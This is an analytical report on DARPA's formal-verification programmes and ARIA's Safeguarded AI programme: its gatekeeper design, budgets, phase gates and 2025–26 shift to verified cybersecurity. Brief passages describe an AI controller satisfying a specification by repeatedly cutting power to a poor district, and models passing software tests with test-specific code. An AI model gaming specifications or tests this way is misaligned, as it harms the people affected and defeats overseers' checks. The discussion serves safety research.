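DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) says that later programmes applied formal methods to old code, security certification and standard software tools. One of them, SafeDocs, worked on parsers, the programs that read incoming files and messages. Hackers often exploit parser errors, for instance by sending a document that the parser misreads. SafeDocs developed tools to describe file formats precisely and to build verified parsers for common document types. Another programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to help engineers design protection against cyberattacks into a system from the start.

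PROVERS, a more recent programme, is developing tools to help engineers who are not specialists in formal methods and to reduce the work of repairing proofs. One of its teams includes Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, which had worked on the HACMS aircraft. In a simulated surveillance mission, the team ran unmodified software for controlling a group of drones on seL4 (Collins Aerospace, 2025). This resembles the second phase of HACMS, in which seL4 isolated the unverified camera software.

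DARPA says HACMS's tools have reached parts of the US government and defence and commercial companies, and that it has applied them to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It does not say how many systems now use them. It also acknowledges that, until recently, complexity kept defence contractors from widely adopting formally verified software.

At the 2024 session, a questioner said that people had been hearing about formal methods for 20 years and asked how to get past the problem. The official suggested using them to speed up the security approval that military software needs before it can be used. If tools could produce the paperwork in a day instead of half a year, developers would have a reason to use them even if they cared little about proofs. The official also suggested crashing a real aircraft to make people take cyberattacks seriously. Both ideas were ways to create demand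 for formal methods, which suggests DARPA no longer saw the technology as the only obstacle.

### From DARPA to ARIA

Fisher went back to Tufts University after leaving DARPA in 2014. She later returned to DARPA to run the office responsible for much of its software research, and then became chief executive of ARIA. By then, ARIA was already using HACMS to help justify funding cybersecurity research under Safeguarded AI.

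In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said DARPA had proved a decade earlier that formally verified software could be "meaningfully secure". In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, Nora Ammann says more cautiously that HACMS showed this was possible "in principle", but that the effort of producing proofs has scaled poorly as systems get bigger.

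Ammann's version is closer to what HACMS found. The red-team tests are good evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers, even if the person who started the programme now runs the agency citing them. But they don't show that anyone can produce such software cheaply for a power grid or a hospital. ARIA is betting that AI will do most of the work of producing it. ARIA also has to decide who will maintain its own open-source tools after Safeguarded AI ends, the same problem seL4's developers faced.

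### A fresh test or a standing commitment?

Each time DARPA renewed its support for formal verification, it may have been running a fresh test. HACMS tested whether proofs could protect a real vehicle, SafeDocs tested whether they could make parsers safe, and PROVERS is testing whether ordinary engineers can use them. A funder with no previous investment might well choose to investigate the PROVERS question today, because HACMS showed that the method worked but needed too many experts.

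It could also mean that successive fixed-term programmes conceal a standing commitment. PROVERS uses the same kernel as HACMS and one of the same contractors, and Fisher returned to a senior position from which she could influence what came next. Slow adoption can also become an argument for renewal, since some obstacle always remains for another programme to remove. Each programme may look reasonable when its manager pitches it, without anyone asking whether the whole series has been worth the money.

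A standing commitment would not necessarily be lock-in. The GAO's findings suggest that sustained interest can help a technology reach users, and attackers' growing use of AI has strengthened the case for secure software, so a sensible funder could decide to start this research now. But if DARPA has a long-term commitment, reviewing it openly would be better than relying on a new pitch every few years.

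DARPA's records of rejected pitches would help show whether the renewals were real decisions. They probably were if DARPA's leaders turned down proposals for more formal verification about as often as proposals in other subjects. It would also help to know how much of the money went to new teams, and whether anyone without ties to the earlier programmes judged the pitches.

The labour a proof requires is another useful measure. Proving seL4 correct took about 11 person-years for 10,000 lines of code. The later programmes have achieved something important if engineers without specialist training can now verify a similar program in one person-year. If it still takes ten, DARPA should be able to give a good explanation for continuing.

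A fair test would also compare full proofs with cheaper methods. Fisher and colleagues describe INFER, a tool that Facebook used to check each change to its apps in less than ten minutes. INFER proves much less than seL4's developers did, since it rules out only certain kinds of bug, but programmers can use it every day. For many systems, DARPA might prevent more attacks by funding such tools.

The strongest evidence that DARPA is testing the idea afresh would be a successor programme that missed its targets and was not renewed. It would also count if military services and manufacturers paid increasing amounts to maintain seL4, because they could spend the money on something else.

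## How ARIA set up Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI aimed to do for AI systems that control things like power grids what HACMS had done for aircraft software. ARIA launched the programme in April 2024, as The Next Web (2024) reported, and planned to spend £59m on it over four years. Its programme manager, David Dalrymple ("davidad"), was a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin. According to ARIA, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy.

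### ARIA's legal design

In July 2020 the British government announced plans to spend £800m on a research agency broadly modelled on ARPA. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) list the features the government wanted to copy. Programme managers would lead long-term programmes with ambitious goals, have a lot of autonomy, and work in a culture that tolerated failure. The department expected ARIA to achieve only a small fraction of its goals.

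The UK's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* became law on 24 February 2022 and bars ministers from dissolving ARIA for ten years. After that, they must consult ARIA and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament before dissolving it. The Act allows the responsible minister to fund ARIA but does not require it. The minister can also order ARIA to stop work on national security grounds. The Act gives ministers no equivalent power to cancel research merely because it looks wasteful, although they can attach conditions to ARIA's funding.

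ARIA's chief executive can be appointed at most twice, for up to five years each time. The Act sets no such limit for programme managers, whose terms ARIA decides with the minister's consent. An ARIA programme manager's end date is therefore set by policy, unlike that of many DARPA managers, and ARIA could change that policy without going back to Parliament.

Unlike DARPA, which has the armed forces, ARIA also has no obvious customer. It is legally separate from the government and has to consider the benefit to the UK, which can mean economic growth, innovation or a better quality of life, so almost any good research could qualify.

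### The gatekeeper

In his original thesis, first published in February 2024, Dalrymple objected that companies judge AI by tests, which reveal little about how it responds to prompts nobody tried. He wanted a guarantee that covered every situation within a mathematical description of the environment where the AI would work.

A "gatekeeper" would provide this guarantee. It would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of the part of the world the AI can affect, and a safety specification, which sets out the outcomes to avoid and how unlikely they must be. It would also need a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. AI systems would help experts write the model and specification, and people would audit both. A much more capable AI, isolated from the outside world, could search for the proof. A simple, formally verified program would check the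 proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found it.

One suggested use for Safeguarded AI was balancing a power grid. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) puts the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7bn in 2022/3. The grid's frequency should stay close to 50 hertz, and it falls when demand exceeds supply. If the frequency moves too far, equipment starts to disconnect and people can lose power.

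Suppose an AI decides when large batteries should charge and discharge. The world model would contain equations for how the grid's frequency responds to a power shortage, along with ranges for demand and wind and the chance that a power station fails. The specification might require that the chance of the frequency leaving the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz on any given day is below 1 in 10,000.

One kind of proof assigns every possible state of the grid a danger score of zero or more. The score is below 1 wherever the AI may start and at least 10,000 wherever the frequency is outside its limits. The proof shows that, from any state, the AI's next action will not raise the score on average. A score that starts below 1 and never rises on average must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 10,000, because otherwise its average would be at least 1. Finding a suitable scoring method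 may be extremely hard, but checking one is usually much easier.

Because it may be too difficult to prove in advance that a neural network will behave well in every state, Dalrymple's thesis also allowed for checks while the system was running. Before each action, a fast verifier would check that a simple backup controller could still bring the grid back to safety afterwards. If the check failed or took too long, the backup would take over. This would be safe because the previous check had established that the backup could recover from the current state.

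The thesis gives a more general specification too. In simplified form, it is:

P(the AI's actions lead to harm, and doing nothing would not have) < 1/10,000

Under this rule, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the AI. This seems fair, but an AI could then pass despite failing to prevent a blackout it could easily have stopped. A grid operator would need a separate requirement for performance.

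Dalrymple set out the wider approach with 16 co-authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), ranks methods of verification from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is at level 1, and a proven upper limit on the chance of failure is at level 9. The paper sets level 8, where a tester can work out how much remains unchecked, as the minimum for strong guarantees. ARIA's revised programme thesis also accepted level 7, where a method would cover every possibility if it ran forever but doesn't show how much it has covered so far. The programme's "guarantees" could therefore be considerably weaker than a proof.

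### The £59m plan

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to disprove a claim that sceptics might make. The amounts below come from adding up its calls for proposals.

| Technical area | Claim to disprove | Planned funding |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | £22.1m |
| TA2, machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete with ordinary AI | £19.0m |
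| TA3, applications | Nobody would use such AI even if it existed | £13.8m |

The total is about £55m, which leaves roughly £4m of the announced budget outside these calls.

TA1 had four parts. TA1.1, which started with £3.5m, would develop a mathematical language for writing world models, specifications and proofs. TA1.2 would turn that language into working software. TA1.3 would design its user interfaces, so that a grid engineer, for example, could correct a world model without being a mathematician. ARIA set aside £4.4m for TA1.4, which would study how the public and other affected groups could decide what risks were acceptable.

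TA2 would train AI systems to write world models, reason about them, check that plans are safe, and control equipment. TA1's software was to be open source, but ARIA wanted tight security for TA2's work. A method that makes AI reliably meet any specification would also work for someone with a harmful one.

TA3 would find users and build products for them. ARIA had planned to start this area last, but moved it forward after readers of the thesis told it to learn earlier what users needed. Its August 2024 call invited companies that would build products and organisations that might use them. ARIA hoped that by 2028 an operator would be using the technology in real work, in a field where full adoption could be worth billions of pounds.

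The same call excluded verified software, the kind of work HACMS had done. ARIA thought verified software suited the gatekeeper approach very well, but that AI researchers already believed it was possible and valuable. ARIA wanted to change people's minds about something harder. It did give secure software a much larger role after the programme changed course in 2025.

### The planned stopping points

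Most of the money was to go out in stages.

| Area | First stage | Decision | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | 12 months, 3 to 6 teams | Go/no-go, about June 2026 | 15 or 18 more months, £14.2m for both stages |
| TA1.4 | Up to 18 months, 2 to 6 teams, £3.4m | New call, late 2026 | £1m |
| TA2 | 3.5 months, up to 5 teams, £1m | November 2025 | One team until the end of 2027, £18m |
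| TA3 | Until March 2026, about 10 teams, £5.4m | July 2026 | 2 to 4 teams until the end of 2027, £8.4m |

The go/no-go decision for TA1.2 and TA1.3 was the most conventional phase gate. In its February 2025 call, ARIA said it would close projects that had no viable way forward. TA1.2's teams would have to show that they could work out what the software needed to do, while TA1.3's would have to design and test a few interfaces. The call included no pass marks, so the decision would depend heavily on the judgement of Dalrymple's team.

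The timing was also awkward because ARIA would have to judge the software teams about three months before they had a complete description of what they were supposed to build. ARIA's April 2025 schedule had TA1.1 delivering the full specification of its mathematical language in September 2026. A team with a poor plan could fail before then, but even a good plan might not fit the full specification.

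TA2's first stage was a much weaker test. It paid teams of one or two full-time staff to write a proposal for the £18m award, and unfunded teams could also apply. ARIA could compare plans and people, but the stage's 3.5 months left little time to learn which technical approach worked. ARIA did promise a high bar and warned that it might fund nobody.

Much of the selection concerned the organisation that would do the work. Companies and universities could not hold the grant, though they could help create a British non-profit that would. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. ARIA asked for a 50-page application, with up to 40 pages on matters such as governance, security and recruitment, and at most 10 on the technical questions. ARIA had reason to care about who would control a powerful and secret technology. But these conditions must have ruled out some strong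 research groups, and the original thesis had already listed as an open question whether the programme could attract good enough TA2 applicants.

With only one winner, ARIA would have depended on a single team as much as DARPA did on CALO's. TA3's teams were supposed to write the benchmarks for TA2, which would have helped because they were not competing for TA2's £18m. But they would have reported to the same programme manager as the TA2 team, and their own products depended on TA2 succeeding.

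Other parts of the programme also relied on TA2. Its team was supposed to approve the requirements for TA1.2 and TA1.3 in May 2026 and take over maintenance of their code in August or September 2027. The handover was ARIA's original plan for maintaining its tools after the programme, but ARIA cancelled TA2 in 2025. Funding nobody in TA2 could save £18m, but it would also leave TA1's software without one of its main users.

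TA3 came closest to the ARPA model's usual pattern of starting many teams and keeping a few. In the first stage, teams would write world models by hand, first for simple problems and then for harder ones. ARIA would judge whether they understood their customers, could get the necessary data and had a credible route to real use. It first planned to choose the second-stage teams in early 2026, but in its April 2025 schedule it moved the selection of application areas to July. That left less than 18 months to build a product or run a trial.

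### What the grant agreement allows

ARIA could stop a project before these dates. Its *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (version dated 30 October 2024) provides for a review every quarter. Under clause 6.2, ARIA can then let the work continue, raise or cut the grant, change what the team must deliver, demand improvements, or end the agreement. Changes to the work need the team's written consent, but under clause 2.3 the team may not unreasonably refuse.

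Clause 22.6 is broader, allowing either side to end all or part of the grant at any time with 60 days' notice, without having to show that the other is at fault. If ARIA does this, it pays reasonable costs that the team can't avoid, such as a lease it can't cancel, but never more in total than the grant's original maximum. ARIA can end the agreement faster if a team breaks its terms or fails to improve after agreeing a plan to do so.

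These terms make an ARIA grant much easier to stop than a traditional US federal grant, but in one respect harder to stop than DARPA's phase-by-phase contracts. ARIA planned to award TA1.2 and TA1.3 teams funding for their full 27 or 30 months, so it has to act to stop a weak project unless the individual grant says otherwise.

A team can also leave after 60 days, for instance if it gets a better offer or loses faith in the programme's thesis. Losing a small TA3 project this way would do little harm, but losing the only TA2 team could have wrecked the programme.

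ARIA's *The Creator experience* tells teams to expect these powers to matter. It predicts that at least 30% to 50% of projects may change direction in a major way, which can mean closing a project or giving it more money. Because the forecast covers changes as well as closures, it isn't comparable with ARPA-E's cancellation rate. Applicants can still learn from it that a three-year grant may end early, which could matter a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to move to Britain for the job.

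### Can a proof reach the harms that matter?

A proof about an AI system doesn't cover anything its world model leaves out. Critics of Dalrymple's approach doubted that anyone could build good enough models of the places where AI might do the most damage. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules. Even with such rules, Dickson says, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic made a similar point about biology in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

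Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model doesn't have to be perfect, because it can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a proven guarantee will hold for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. The results can be discouraging. Suppose the grid's AI acts once a minute and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute. Over a day of 1,440 minutes, the formula gives 99.86%, so the risk from a faulty model could be as high as 1 in 700, about 14 times the 1 in 10,000 that the proof allows. Over a year, the formula gives only 59%.

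This is a worst case, since a wrong model won't always lead to a blackout. The harder problem is finding *ε*. It doesn't follow from the proof, so somebody has to estimate it from tests and past experience, the kind of evidence Dalrymple wanted to rely on less.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list everything people might do, without predicting which they will choose, and that the proof should cover the whole list. This is safer than guessing, but the standard can easily be too strict. If the list includes every household switching on every appliance at once, probably no controller could meet it.

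They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a guarantee has to cover every harmful route, while an attacker needs only one plan that works and can ignore everything irrelevant to it. The AI's model may also be in a form that no human can audit.

Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because an engineer can see and object to the grid model's assumption that no more than one power station will fail at a time. Such an assumption would be hard to find inside a neural network.

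Writing the specification is a separate difficulty, because even with a perfect world model, someone would still have to decide what to forbid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague and that a simple substitute can fail once an AI starts optimising for it. In the grid example, the AI could keep the frequency within limits by repeatedly cutting off the same poor district. If the operator added a rule against that, the AI might start wearing out the batteries instead. A chatbot that gives advice on anything might need an endless list of such rules.

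Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches also have to define what an AI should do, and that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also point out that people can often specify safety for a whole system when they can't for its parts. For example, nobody has a precise definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian, but a rule that a car must not hit one is much easier to write. These replies are convincing for cars and power grids but weaker for harms such as manipulation, where people disagree about whether any harm has occurred.

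Finding the proofs may be the easiest part. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that strong guarantees take a lot of specialist labour even for fairly simple software, but they expected AI to take over much of it. Since 2024, AI systems have become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. But if a controller is unsafe under some conditions in the world model, no search will find a valid proof that it is safe, and somebody has to retrain the controller or narrow the conditions in which it may operate.

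ARIA avoided the worst of these problems by looking for applications in fields that scientists already understood well and where small measurement errors would not ruin the predictions. This was sensible for a four-year programme, since a first demonstration should be achievable. But success on a power grid would not have answered Dickson or Hatfield-Dodds, whose doubts were strongest about fields that ARIA had deliberately left out.

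Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write formally verified software, but thinks it would be uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. Dalrymple had anticipated this objection in the thesis, with a simplified game-theory model of whether the main AI developers would agree to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers until the world had good enough defences against rogue AI. Under its assumptions, such an agreement could hold if building those defences took less than 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. A better-run power grid would contribute to that 5%, but it would give a company little reason to stop selling a general-purpose assistant while its competitors kept selling theirs.

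## How Safeguarded AI changed course in 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025 ARIA called off the competition for Safeguarded AI's largest award, £18m for machine learning, without choosing a winner. Over the following year it cancelled the next round of work on applications such as power grids, appointed a new programme manager and put £22m into cybersecurity.

### The £18m award

ARIA planned to take applications for the award from 25 June to 1 October (ARIA, 2025). The winner, a single non-profit, would have run all of TA2's machine-learning research until the end of 2027.

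Shortly before the deadline, the programme manager, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. He had planned TA2 because he thought the programme needed its own team to develop AI that could write world models and find proofs, but he now expected general-purpose models to do much of this soon. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he predicted. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had found the same trend.

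In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said "it didn't occur to me" to abandon the selection so late until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA had always reserved the right to fund nobody, so the £18m might well have stayed unspent even if the competition had continued to the end. Stopping early mainly saved time, though much less for the applicants, who had presumably done most of the work on their applications by then. It also means nobody will know whether one of them could have changed Dalrymple's mind.

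Dalrymple made the decision, and this account comes from an interview with him that his employer published, but it isn't especially flattering. He already doubted that the award was worth making and had the authority to propose stopping, yet he was going to see the process through until a colleague questioned it. A new answer to Heilmeier's second question, about how people do something today and what limits them, prompted the change, rather than an end date or a failed test. TA2's research hadn't started, so there were no results to judge.

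Later events suggest that Dalrymple was largely right. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its general-purpose model, Claude, had written formal proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. A TA2 team would have been less than a year into its work by then. But TA2 was also supposed to train AI to control physical equipment safely, and proofs about software libraries don't show that general-purpose models can do that.

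### Power grids and a new manager

Early in 2026 ARIA cancelled the second stage of TA3, which would have given two to four teams £8.4m to turn their work on power grids, supply chains and similar systems into products or trials.

TA3 was meant to demonstrate a safer way of selling AI. A company would offer a restricted service with a guarantee for one kind of job, rather than a chatbot that will attempt almost any request. ARIA now thought that AI progress had disproved an assumption behind this plan, that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI is useful to attackers as well as to everyone else. If attackers can already get hold of a dangerous model, a safer service for grid operators won't keep it from them. ARIA decided to concentrate on cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent.

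Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, a move ARIA described as his own decision. Nora Ammann succeeded him. She had been the programme's technical specialist since before it began and was one of the two colleagues in the conversation about TA2. According to ARIA, she had "effectively been running" the programme alongside him. The handover therefore preserved a lot of knowledge but did not bring in someone with a fresh view of the thesis.

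In November 2025 ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but the thesis Ammann published in May 2026 changed the vision too. The original aim was to persuade the world to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

This second reason challenges the programme more fundamentally than faster AI progress does. If general-purpose models can do TA2's work, ARIA can still build the same gatekeeper without paying for TA2. But if AI developers won't agree to use gatekeepers, even an excellent one on a power grid will do little to restrain the most powerful systems. Ammann linked to measurements from METR and another research group, Epoch AI, to support the claim about AI progress, but offered no comparable evidence about the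 prospects for agreement.

### What ARIA stopped and what it kept

The cancellations applied to future awards. Together they came to £26.4m, or nearly half of the programme's announced £59m.

| Part of the original plan | Stopped | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, mathematical tools | Nothing announced | Existing contracts, funding and objectives, plus the £18m from TA2 |
| TA2, machine learning | The £18m award | Nothing beyond the first stage, which paid for proposals |
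| TA3, applications | The £8.4m second stage | First-stage projects, until their scheduled end |

TA3's first stage had nine teams, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let all nine finish and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Under the original plan, it could have competed for funding to use the models. After the cancellation, it needed an extension or another funder to continue.

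In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked 11 of the first 18 TA1 theory projects as "Active" and seven as "Closed", out of 22 on ARIA's list. Most of the seven probably reached their end dates rather than being cut, since ARIA said early in 2026 that it was not changing any TA1 contracts. Seven out of 18 is 39%, which is within the range that ARIA forecasts for major changes of direction, but this share doesn't measure such changes because "Closed" also includes projects that finished on time.

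The £18m went into TA1, on top of its original budget of about £22m, to make the tools more ambitious and deliver them sooner.

The published amounts are hard to reconcile, however. TA1's original budget plus the £18m comes to about £40m. Adding £22m for cybersecurity and up to £6.4m for the first stages of TA2 and TA3 brings the total to more than £68m, but ARIA still describes the programme as backed by £59m. Some grants may have cost less than planned, or ARIA may have moved some of the money it added to TA1 elsewhere.

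### The second thesis

Ammann's thesis starts from a different problem, which is that AI agents can now write software far faster than people can check it. The programme's answer is a set of open-source tools that would let many agents write software and prove it correct at the same time, while people decide what "correct" means.

Ammann also renumbered the technical areas. TA1 is now "tooling" and TA2 is applications, so the scheme no longer has a machine-learning area.

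TA1's theorists are still working on a common mathematical language that must describe software, physical machinery and neural networks together. Ammann compares this goal to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which underlies the SQL databases used by banks and most other businesses. The software teams are building something like a database for proofs. It would store programs, specifications and proofs as linked objects instead of text files. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands of agents could try different approaches without waiting for one another.

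For example, suppose a water company wants a firewall for its pumping stations, with a rule that no message from outside reaches a pump without valid credentials. If an agent found a way to make the firewall faster, it would have to attach a proof that the rule still holds, and a small trusted program would check the proof before the database accepted the new code. If two agents made changes that were each safe but broke the rule when combined, the database would identify the broken rule, whereas ordinary version-control software would show only the clashing lines of text.

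The company's engineers have to get the rule right, though they don't have to read the code or trust the agents. If the rule doesn't cover the laptop that a contractor plugs in for maintenance, the proof offers no protection against an attack from that laptop. Part of TA1 is therefore about ways to help people find such gaps. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which invited teams to apply for the new money, Ammann conceded that getting specifications right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

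A verified firewall was also Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to communicate over dedicated wires, but now often use the internet, where attackers can reach them. He thought AI companies would want to train their models on tasks such as building a verified firewall, because a proof checker is hard to cheat. A model can pass a set of software tests by writing code that handles only those tests, whereas a proof has to cover every case. If that training made the next models better at using ARIA's tools, the tools would become more useful.

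ARIA excluded verified software from TA3 in 2024. The new thesis reverses that by making cybersecurity the first application, and it leaves power grids and medical devices for later.

### Eight-week cycles

On 20 May 2026, Ammann's programme offered £20m to teams that would use AI to build and verify security software. It planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build the software, at £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one "red team" to attack it, at £2m to £3m. By late November, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22m. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

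The blue teams work in cycles of eight weeks:

1. For six weeks, a team builds a piece of software and proves that it meets a stated specification. The red team can watch everything it does.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the software. It reports what it tried and how to repeat any attack that worked.
3. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA.

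One of ARIA's suggested targets is a verified server for SSH, the system that administrators use to log in to computers remotely. An attacker can send such a server any data without logging in, so a single bug may expose millions of machines to attack. A team might first verify the code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in. If the proofs went well, the team could move on to the code that runs several connections at once, and eventually to a complete server that companies could install in place of their existing one. If AI models improved partway through, the team could skip a step.

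The work began on 1 September 2026 and has to finish by the end of November 2027. Those 65 weeks could hold eight cycles, but there will probably be seven because ARIA also has to fit in workshops and a final showcase. Most teams will have two to four people, and ARIA expects each team to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles this could come to £1.4m, about half the average grant.

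The red team has to be independent of the blue teams, unlike the testers of DARPA's office assistant RADAR, and ARIA pays it under a separate service contract. It has only one week per cycle to attack every blue team's software, although it can prepare while the teams are building. HACMS's hackers spent six weeks at a stretch on a single drone, so if ARIA's red team finds nothing, that will be weaker evidence of security than HACMS produced.

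The cycle is also less strict than an ordinary phase gate. At the end, ARIA and the team decide what to build next, and a team that has failed may get an easier target. ARIA's criteria include how precise the specification is, how well the software resists attack and whether anyone is likely to adopt it, but they have no pass marks. ARIA can end a weak grant under its usual terms, but this doesn't happen automatically.

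### How much AI changes between gates

ARIA chose short cycles because it could not predict what AI would be able to verify a year later. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a rough idea of the problem. It introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI model completes half the time. If a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, its time horizon is ten hours.

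METR's data for 2026 suggest that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a slightly longer doubling time of four months for METR's original graph. At the faster rate, a model with a ten-hour horizon at the start of a 12-month phase would be succeeded by one with a horizon of about 100 hours by the end.

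| Interval | Example | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | One cybersecurity cycle | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | ARIA's regular grant reviews | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | First stage for TA1's software teams | 10 times |
| 18 months | One phase of HACMS | 32 times |
| 25 months | The planned £18m award | about 120 times |

A pass mark that looks ambitious at the start of a 12-month phase may therefore be trivial by the end. A manager could then mistake general progress in AI for success by the team. The £18m award had a bigger problem, because its winner would have had to choose a research plan in 2025 that would still make sense in late 2027.

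The comparison is limited because METR's measure works best for tasks that a computer can check. In the tests that Newsroom America describes, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Finding a proof is the sort of task where AI is improving fastest, because the checker gives a definite answer. Deciding whether a specification covers every realistic attack depends much more on judgement. A tenfold rise in the time horizon might therefore let a team prove much more without making it any better at choosing what to prove.

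A longer time horizon also doesn't translate directly into larger verified programs. Ammann's call cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which ordinary language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny but only 27% in another language, Lean. ARIA will have to learn from the cycles how quickly the teams' capabilities are growing.

Short cycles can also discourage ambitious work. In the 1980s, frequent public demonstrations pushed the builders of DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle towards whatever would work by the next date. A blue team with six weeks to build something has a similar reason to pick a target it knows it can finish. ARIA tries to limit this by asking for a series of increasingly difficult targets and approving each one. It has sensibly left TA1's theorists out of the scheme, because six weeks is very little time to invent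 a mathematical language.

### What happens after 2027

In May 2026 Ammann still expected the programme to finish at the end of 2027. Before then, ARIA may give extra funding to a cybersecurity team whose software is ready for wider use, and Ammann has raised the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. A call that late could pay only for very short projects unless ARIA moved the end date, so it is the clearest hint of an extension so far. ARIA has also talked of extending the programme's "scope over time", but a wider scope doesn't necessarily mean a later finish.

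New teams are joining with less time left. Applications for a second cybersecurity round closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions due on 30 November, according to *ARIA*, a notice for applicants from Innovate UK Business Connect. In December ARIA was still accepting proposals for later rounds. A team that starts in February 2027 will have time for at most five cycles.

The tools need maintainers, and cancelling TA2 also removed the team that was due to take over TA1's code in 2027. Ammann's thesis treats maintenance, documentation, standards and governance as open questions for the programme. The main safeguard so far is that TA1's work is open-source or freely licensed by default, which allows others to continue it but provides no funding for them to do so.

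ARIA has planned further ahead for the cybersecurity software. Teams own what they build but must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them. If a team has done nothing to bring its software into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require the team to release the code. ARIA could therefore still be enforcing these terms in late 2028, a year after the programme is due to end.

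### Escape from lock-in, or a deeper commitment?

ARIA arguably escaped lock-in. It gave up its largest award, worth £18m, when the reason for making it had weakened, even though it had spent months on the competition. Many funders would have made the award simply because they had announced it. ARIA then dropped the applications that were meant to prove the original thesis, and admitted that the political strategy behind them was unlikely to work in time. It made these changes within about two years of the launch, without waiting for an end date.

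But every change left the programme more committed to formal methods. ARIA moved the money for machine learning to mathematical tools, and the new call excludes any project without "meaningful formal assurances", so a team that could protect more computers with better automated testing cannot apply. The new manager helped to run the old programme, and Kathleen Fisher, ARIA's chief executive since the change, started HACMS. Formal methods had already had their best results in cybersecurity, so success there would be weak evidence that proofs can make AI safe in a hospital or on a power grid.

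The argument for ending TA2 also applies to TA1. ARIA's programmes are supposed to fund work that is unlikely to happen without them. If general-purpose AI made a specialised machine-learning team unnecessary, it might make specialised proof tools unnecessary too. Anthropic's 123 libraries show that formal verification was a good bet, but also that an AI company will pay for some of it. ARIA can reply that companies have less reason to build shared tools that work with their competitors' models, or to develop the mathematics for physical systems that nobody is yet paying them to verify.

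TA1 gained more money than any other part of the programme but has faced less visible scrutiny. ARIA had scheduled a go/no-go decision on its software teams for about June 2026. In May, Ammann described TA1 as "fully funded", which may mean only that ARIA had allocated the money but had not yet made the decision. If all the teams continued automatically, TA1 faced a weaker test than the rest of the programme.

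A sensible funder starting in 2026 would probably have chosen the cybersecurity projects. AI has made attacks cheaper and proofs easier, and the red team can show within weeks how well a piece of software resists attack. The extra £18m for TA1 is harder to judge, because it rests on a prediction that AI agents will need a new kind of proof database. The cybersecurity teams could test this prediction. ARIA expects them to work with a variety of existing proof systems, so they can succeed without TA1's tools. If several of them switch to those tools by late 2027 because they are more productive with them, the extra money will have been justified. If none switch, ARIA will have little reason to fund a successor.

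## When programme managers are attached to their own thesis

Programme managers usually arrive believing in an idea, and the ARPA model tends to protect that belief. Researchers who think the thesis is wrong rarely bid and are unlikely to be chosen if they do, so progress reports come from people who share the manager's view and want the next phase of funding. The manager also writes or approves the tests. Because the appointment lasts only a few years, a manager who stops a failing programme halfway through may have no time to start another.

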